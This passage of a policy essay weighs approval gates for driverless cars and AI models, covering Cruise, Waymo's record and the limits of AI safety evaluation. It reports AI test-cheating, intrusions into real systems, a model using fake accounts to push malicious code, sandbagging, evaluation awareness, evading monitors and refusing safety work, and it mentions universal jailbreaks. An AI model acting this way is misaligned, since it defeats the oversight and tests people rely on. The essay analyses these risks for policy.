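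Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV says it saw video only up to the car's first stop, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Staff who knew about the dragging had decided to rely on the video instead of mentioning it themselves. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

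The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying the cars weren't safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

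The penalties came later and totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum next to the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500 and agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing competition and the cost of expanding. Losing the permits was only one of the reasons, but by then Cruise had gone more than a year without carrying passengers in driverless cars, while Waymo was gaining riders.

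None of California's permit stages had caught the flaw that caused the dragging. It is so rare for a person to end up under a car after a collision with another vehicle that 100,000 test miles would almost certainly not have included a case. California did well to stop the company 22 days after the crash, though it might have taken longer if the DMV had relied only on Cruise for information.

### Waymo's record

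Waymo had the same permission as Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and its record has been far better. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
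|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeway crashes and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

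People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the data and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag goes off, and those were also 82% lower.

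The comparison has other limits. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so a dangerous recent update could be hard to see among years of good driving.

Teoh and colleagues made an independent check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. To avoid guessing how many human crashes went unreported, they read descriptions of driverless car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that result is based on two crashes.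 The researchers acknowledge that their judgments were subjective, and they could study only Waymo's crash rate because other companies don't publish enough mileage data.

Neither analysis shows much about deaths. At the national rate in the RAND calculation, 271 million miles would lead to about three deaths, so Waymo has only just driven far enough for a record of no deaths to be meaningful. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a count of all deaths in crashes involving Waymos would include this one. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes.

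### The freeway bar

The 82% figure also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars had problems in 2026. The company had tested on California freeways for years before offering public rides on them in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing six of these events on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. In May, a Bay Area passenger described in a post how a car sped through a construction zone with the police behind it, and wrote, "Genuinely thought we were about to die" (quoted in SFist, 2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled about 4,000 cars. By then there had been 13 incidents, and the recall was the fleet's sixth (Roads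 & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*).

The problem returned after Waymo went back to the freeways. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

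Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, but the DMV didn't need to wait for an injury. A car that drives among road workers at night may miss them several times before it hits one, so regulators can detect a danger from near misses long before they could from deaths.

The response was also narrower than the one against Cruise. The DMV added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)). Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets, but on freeways it could only test with a trained specialist in the car, which in effect returned it to the first stage of testing there.

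Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Outside California, Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost the service (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November the company filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals but something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

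A recall doesn't guarantee that the fault is gone. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software to make its cars wait for school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Most of the violations came after Waymo declared the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked.

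### What did the permits add?

Waymo would probably have done much of this without California's permits. It tests on closed courses before public roads, and it had its own safety case before the state required one. It stopped its freeway service in May, months before the DMV's ban, and in November it stopped service in places where California has no authority. It would lose customers as well as permits after a serious crash.

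The table of Waymo's crashes allows a rough comparison between California and other states. For most of the period it covers, Arizona, Texas and Georgia required much less than California before a driverless car could carry passengers. If California's permit requirements had made Waymo's cars much safer there, one might expect fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco and Los Angeles than in Phoenix and Austin, but the rates are slightly higher in the two Californian cities. This doesn't show that the permits achieved nothing, because the streets are different, and whatever Waymo learned while satisfying California may have made its cars safer everywhere.

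The new mileage rule is unlikely to slow Waymo much either, because its fleet drives millions of miles a week and covers 100,000 miles in less than a day. The rule matters more to a new company with ten cars, which might otherwise remove the safety driver too early.

California's permit rules also changed how Tesla operated. In June 2025 Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat. In California, where it had a permit only for testing with a safety driver, it kept a person behind the wheel. This doesn't show whether the rules prevented a crash.

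The permits made the clearest difference after companies had received them. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide only after California had suspended its permits, and $2.1 million in fines would hardly have forced a company of that size to stop. Under its permit, Waymo could no longer decide for itself when its cars were ready to go back. It had already made that decision once in 2026, and its cars drove into another construction zone.

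## Whether tests can show that an AI model is safe

An AI model's tests can be very different from its later use, whereas a driverless car's test miles are much like the miles it drives afterwards and so give some guide to how it will behave. A release gate for AI could draw on several kinds of evidence, and a pass means something different for each: tests of what a model can do, trials of how much it helps people, attacks on its safeguards, tests of its conduct, and monitoring once people are using it.

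### What the model is able to do

In a capability test, evaluators give a model a task an attacker would need done, or a harmless task that takes the same skill, and count how often it succeeds, so failure is the reassuring result.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several ways developers use these tests, including comparing a new model with an older one. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions than a model the developer has already judged safe enough to release, it probably adds no new biological danger. This comparison works best for models behind the frontier, because a new frontier model usually does better than the old ones.

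A developer can also test for a skill that experts think most attackers lack. If most people can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory experience, the developer checks whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. If it can't, that obstacle remains even if everyone has a copy of the model. But the experts may be wrong about the obstacle, so the developer can instead simulate a long stretch of the attack with and without the model's help, which takes much more time and money.

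Models can score so close to the top of these tests that the tests can't show how much further their abilities go. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated in this way. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

It's also easy to read too much into a score. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how many hours they take skilled humans. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision, and that it isn't the length of time a model can work independently. The 50% success rate also matters for a release gate, because an attacker who made four independent attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding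 at least once.

Models also sometimes try to cheat on tests, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model the institute checked did so on its hacking tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer that was running the test. When a setup mistake by AISI made one test impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Successful cheating makes a model look more able than it is, so in a test of dangerous abilities it is more likely to wrongly stop a release than to wrongly allow one. AISI reads the transcripts by hand to catch cheating, which takes time. It also says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

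### How much it helps a novice

A model can answer difficult biology questions without making a beginner any better at biology. An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people, by giving it to some and comparing them with others who don't have it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one in a laboratory and describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

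Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of laboratory tasks using either AI models or only the internet. Together the tasks modelled reverse genetics, a way of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

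The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn many beginners into competent virologists in one summer, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The trial also measured a stand-in for a real attack.

Trials like this are also slow. By the time the results came out in 2026, developers had already replaced the models tested, and later models may be more helpful to a novice. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's strong biological safeguards partly by saying "we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

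### Whether the safeguards hold

If a model can help with an attack, testers can try to get past the safeguards meant to stop it from helping. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any harmful request.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested by December 2025. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. That is real progress, and it suggests that a pass is best read as showing that testers with this much skill needed at least this long to break the safeguards. Seven hours of expert work will deter someone who is merely curious, but a well-funded group can afford it.

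An attack test also shows only how the safeguards worked for the testers. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for dangerous requests, which it hadn't noticed at the time. It revised its past rating of one chemical and biological risk to a worse one. Testers who attacked a properly working classifier during those months could still have reported an excellent result.

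### How the model behaves

In a conduct test, evaluators give a model an opportunity to do something wrong and observe whether it takes it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to do the work, which is inconvenient but visible to the researcher.

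Passing this kind of test shows that the models behaved acceptably in the situations the researchers thought of, as far as they could tell. Skillful sabotage would look like an ordinary mistake, so researchers can report at most that they found no confirmed instances.

A bad result can be hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A model told that its targets are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real ones. This may excuse the models' behaviour, but the faulty test setup still put real systems at risk.

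### What monitoring can add

Evidence of what a model does with real users comes only after release, and evaluators already rely on it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage, its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). A release requirement can't use such evidence for a first release, but it can for the next, wider one.

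A quiet record is only as good as the monitor. Suppose a developer watches *n* tasks and sees no incident, but the monitor catches only a fraction *d* of incidents. The rule of three then becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

If a monitor that catches every incident finds none in 3,000 tasks, the incident rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the monitor catches only a tenth of incidents, finding none means the rate is probably below one in 100.

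Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows how a developer can miss one. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the July search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

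Testers can't rely on asking a model about its own behavior. In AISI's study of cheating, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also didn't always mention it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning that many monitors check.

Models' visible reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same work for a general audience. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones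 more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The models were following instructions, so the result shows what they are able to do but doesn't measure how often they would do it unprompted. AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### Leaked answers and weak attempts

Test questions often end up in the data that developers train models on. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, its collection of software tasks, have public solutions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that those 64 tasks are almost certainly in frontier models' training data, though it's unclear how many of them are among the 97 HCAST tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark.

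A model that remembers a test's answers from its training data looks more capable than it is. In a test of dangerous abilities, this contamination usually makes the model seem more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. But when two models are compared and only the older one has seen the answers, the new one will look weaker relative to the older one than it really is. Contamination is more worrying in a safety test, because a model trained on a published list of harmful requests may refuse everything on the list and still answer the same requests when they are reworded.

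Testers can also miss an ability because they didn't try hard enough to draw it out. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) let models use 100 million tokens on a simulated attack instead of 10 million, and results improved by up to 59%. A pre-release test at the lower limit would have underestimated what an attacker with the money for more tokens could get from the same model.

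Outside evaluators often lack the time to test a model properly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Underperforming on purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that the model is trying its best. Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, would completely undermine a capability test, because a model hiding an ability gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

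In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of a game that tested ten ways of detecting when a model deliberately underperforms. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team couldn't reliably tell them apart from ordinary models. Further training on a correct answer consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

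The researchers had built these models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so the game measured how well people can detect sandbagging, not how common it is. OpenAI's Astra underperformed undetected only after testers told it to evade monitors. But a release rule that treats failure on a dangerous-capability test as proof of safety depends on the model having tried to pass.

### The Volkswagen problem

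Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. Regulators tested the cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a known pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from clues such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, then turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the cars would have kept passing however many times regulators repeated the test.

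Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, the company admitted what it had done only when regulators made clear that they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Supporters of approval regulation can fairly count this as a success for the power to refuse approval, although the same regulators had approved the cars years earlier.

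An AI model might learn in training to behave better when it seems to be under test, even if nobody intended it to. Investigators were eventually able to find the software that Volkswagen's engineers wrote to cheat emissions tests, but a model that had learned this behavior would have no separate piece of code to find.

Models can recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Today's models are far more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

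Tests understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more tests would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%. The rule of three can't correct for this, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use.

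Good test results are now harder to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested. During an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In March, METR (2026) had already warned that evaluation awareness might be weakening Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6.

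### Training for the test

A developer who finds bad behaviour will train the model to stop it. If the training examples resemble the test, the model's score can improve much more than its behaviour does.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models in fictional ethical dilemmas where the models could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score but didn't improve results on separate audits. Training the models to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though it resembled the test less.

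The result is encouraging for alignment training, since some of it carried over to a different situation. It also means that passing a test required for release is weak evidence of safety unless the examiner knows what the developer trained on or holds back a separate test. Outsiders usually don't know what the developer trained on or whether a test was held back. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

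### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the fullest recent attempt to combine all this evidence. On misalignment, it argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

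Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

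The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that the company announced that month, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions but couldn't check the evidence itself. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

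METR's best guess was that the risk was low, so on this evidence Anthropic's models would probably have passed a gate that required low risk. They would clearly have failed one that required Anthropic to have ruled out dangerous misalignment.

METR had far more access for its next review, which covered the risk that models automate research. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

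*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. The paper also warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it.

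### "Cannot" and "will not"

METR's reasoning in October depended on the difference between a model that cannot do something dangerous and a model that can but will not.

It is easier to show that a model cannot carry out an attack than that it will not, because testers can give it every advantage. They can remove its refusals, give it expert help and good tools, and let it try for days. If it still fails at an early step, a less skilled attacker probably won't get it through all of them. The failures are therefore evidence about many people and situations that nobody tested, provided the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

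Showing that a model will not cause harm is harder than showing that it cannot. A model that is able to cause harm has to behave well in every situation that matters, including strange ones and ones where it appears that nobody is watching. An attacker needs to find only one exception. Testers can check only a sample of these situations, which they choose themselves, and the model may notice that it is being tested.

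It is becoming harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, Anthropic's research tests have saturated, and METR now doubts that Anthropic's models were still below an early warning line in July. In those areas, a release gate will increasingly have to rely on evidence about safeguards and the model's behavior, which is harder to get and easier to misread.

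### What an imperfect test can still justify

A test that can't justify releasing a system to everyone may still be good enough to justify a more limited release.

If the payment assistant has resisted all 300 fraud attempts in a test, its failure rate is probably below 1%. If the vendor lets it pay invoices of up to $1,000 for one customer, who receives 20 forged ones a year, the expected loss is at most about $200 a year. If the vendor gives it to thousands of customers who together receive 200,000 forgeries averaging $50,000 each, a 1% failure rate would mean an expected loss of $100 million. The same test result makes the first release sensible but not the second.

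Limiting an AI system's access can also make it possible again to say that the system cannot cause certain harms. An assistant without the bank password can't send money, even if a fraudster persuades it to try. This holds only if the restriction works, and OpenAI's didn't before the Hugging Face break-in.

The argument for starting with a small group of vetted users is strongest for misuse and ordinary faults. Such a group contains fewer attackers, and a fault that appears in one use in 1,000 will soon show up. The argument is weaker where a single user could do catastrophic harm, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models. It is also weaker for a model that behaves differently under observation, because the model may behave in a closely watched trial as it would in a test. For such a model, limits on its tools and permissions are more useful than a record of good behavior.

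## What delay costs and when it is worth paying

If a safe model waits two months for a test, its users go two months without it. The delay is justified if the test is likely to prevent enough harm to outweigh that loss, and a short formula compares the two.

### When a gate pays

A gate pays when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *B* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the model is harmful, *s* is the chance that the test stops a harmful model, and *L* is the loss avoided by stopping it. On the right, *B* is the benefit the model would bring each day, and *d* is the number of days the release is delayed. In the last term, *f* is the chance that the test stops a safe model, and *V* is the value lost when it does.

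Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. (All the numbers here are invented.) There is a 2% chance that criminals would use it to do $20 billion of damage. A 60-day test would catch half of such models. The model would bring $2 million of benefit a day. The test wrongly stops 5% of safe models, and each false stop loses $1 billion. The expected benefit of the gate is

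0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $200 million

and its expected cost is

($2 million × 60) + (0.98 × 0.05 × $1 billion) = $169 million

so the gate pays, but only by $31 million. The table shows the gain or loss for other values of *L* and *s*.

| Loss avoided (*L*) | Test catches 5% | Test catches 50% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | −$167 million | −$149 million | −$133 million |
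| $20 billion | −$149 million | +$31 million | +$191 million |
| $200 billion | +$31 million | +$1,831 million | +$3,431 million |

Two people can agree about how good the test is and still disagree about this gate, because nobody has a good estimate of *L* or *p* for a new frontier model. Someone who thinks the loss would be $2 billion should reject the gate even if the test is excellent, while someone who thinks it would be $200 billion should accept the gate even if the test misses 19 harmful models in 20.

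Even a huge *L* doesn't justify delaying a release for a test that catches nothing, though, and *s* may be lowest for the models that matter most. A model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested could pass every time.

The formula also helps decide how long to test. Another 30 days of testing would cost $60 million in this example. Each extra percentage point of harmful models caught is worth $4 million, so the extra month makes sense only if it raises *s* by at least 15 points. Castro points out that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. A five-year wait for the invented model would cost over $3.6 billion, about 18 times what the test is worth.

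The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $20 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $400 million, but many people would pay more to avoid the first, especially if society might not recover from it. Adding up everyone's gains and losses also hides that the developer and its customers get most of the benefit while strangers may bear most of the harm. The formula takes *p* as fixed, though a developer that expects a strict test may build a safer model, and it leaves out models that developers never build because they expect a refusal. Finally, it assumes that stopping the model prevents the loss, which isn't true if someone else releases a similar one.

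### What waiting has cost patients

A regulator has its own reasons to give too little weight to the harm that delay causes. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), from the libertarian foundation FEE, argues that newspapers can find the victims when the FDA approves a bad drug, but people who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard".

Deaths caused by delay are hard to count. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that American patients were getting important drugs years after British patients. He estimated that one of these drugs, practolol, could save the lives of 10,000 American heart attack survivors a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and Britain withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Later trials showed that other drugs of the same type did save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell was right that waiting for this type of drug led to deaths,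 even though he was wrong about practolol.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the total cost. He used figures from before the 1962 law, which required proof that drugs worked, to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He also reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have noticed and stopped prescribing them, but sales had mostly held up. He concluded that the law saved patients some money on useless drugs, but that its net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on all their spending on medicines.

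Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged the calculation in the same journal two years later. The number of new drugs had started falling before the law passed. Economists led by Henry Grabowski found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also fell about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. That suggests the American law did real damage to research, but less than Peltzman thought.

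The assumption about doctors is weaker still. The drugs in the CAST trial sold well while they were killing patients, so steady sales don't show that a drug works. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's method would have counted continued sales of many of these as a benefit.

More recent evidence suggests that shortening the wait can be worthwhile. From 1992, drug companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if the faster decisions caused all the harm from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew, patients lost at most about 56,000 years. But Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before the FDA's new review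 deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Hiring reviewers reduces *d* but not *s*, whereas a deadline can reduce both.

### Why one threshold doesn't suit every product

A drug for a deadly disease with no treatment has a very large *V*, because patients who don't get it will probably die. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, worked out what this means for drug trials. They used data on how much harm each disease does in the United States to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a good one. They then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

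In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that for pancreatic cancer, a useless drug's chance of passing should be 27.9% instead of the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that 2.5% was already too lenient. A single standard is therefore too strict for some drugs and too lenient for others.

The pancreatic cancer figure calls for some caution, because the right standard depends on how many of the candidate drugs work, as well as on the disease. If 100 drugs enter trials, ten of them work, and each of those ten has a 90% chance of passing, then about nine working drugs and 25 useless ones would pass under the lenient standard. A patient choosing from the approved drugs would usually get one that did nothing, and companies would have less reason to run the larger trials that could identify the ones that work.

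The case against a single threshold is at least as strong for AI. If the payment assistant pays a forged invoice, the customer loses some money and the vendor can switch the feature off the same day. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, switching it off afterwards doesn't help the people who are already ill. A rule strict enough for the pathogen risk would keep the payment assistant off the market for no good reason. The same model can also pose both dangers, which is an argument for setting a separate threshold for each ability or use, as developers already do.

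With a single threshold, companies can't lobby to have their products moved into an easier category, and a court could check compliance more easily. These are reasons to keep the number of categories small and define them in advance, but they don't justify having only one.

The size of *L* also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A fault that might do damage for a week in a hosted model can do damage for years in an open-weight one. By the formula, open-weight models should face the strictest gates, but they are also the hardest to impose gates on, because many of the best come from companies outside the United States.

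### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Castro argues that restrictions on American developers would do little to keep dangerous abilities from determined criminals, who could download a foreign model instead. How much this matters depends on how soon a comparable model appears.

Open-weight models are usually estimated to trail the best models in general ability by about four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of that length on its combined index since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using data on how long a task models can complete. The gap can be shorter for a single release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that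 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These estimates count from a closed model's public release, but developers may have had equally good models for months before then. Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

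Hacking ability is the more relevant measure for a gate meant to stop cyberattacks, and the gap there seems a little wider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model.

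Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to keep releasing weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that "they still make money in a number of ways" (*China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot, for example, can still sell subscriptions and access to its model even when other companies host copies. The United States can't simply order a Chinese company to stop. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that even at home, recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

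The objection that others will release their models anyway is weaker for accidents than for attacks. A criminal will look for whichever model is easiest to misuse, but a company that buys the payment assistant will use that one, so testing it protects the company regardless of what a rival in another country releases.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi

A developer of open-weight models can also hold back some of a model's abilities. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training material, including its reinforcement learning environments, while keeping the model's ordinary programming skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

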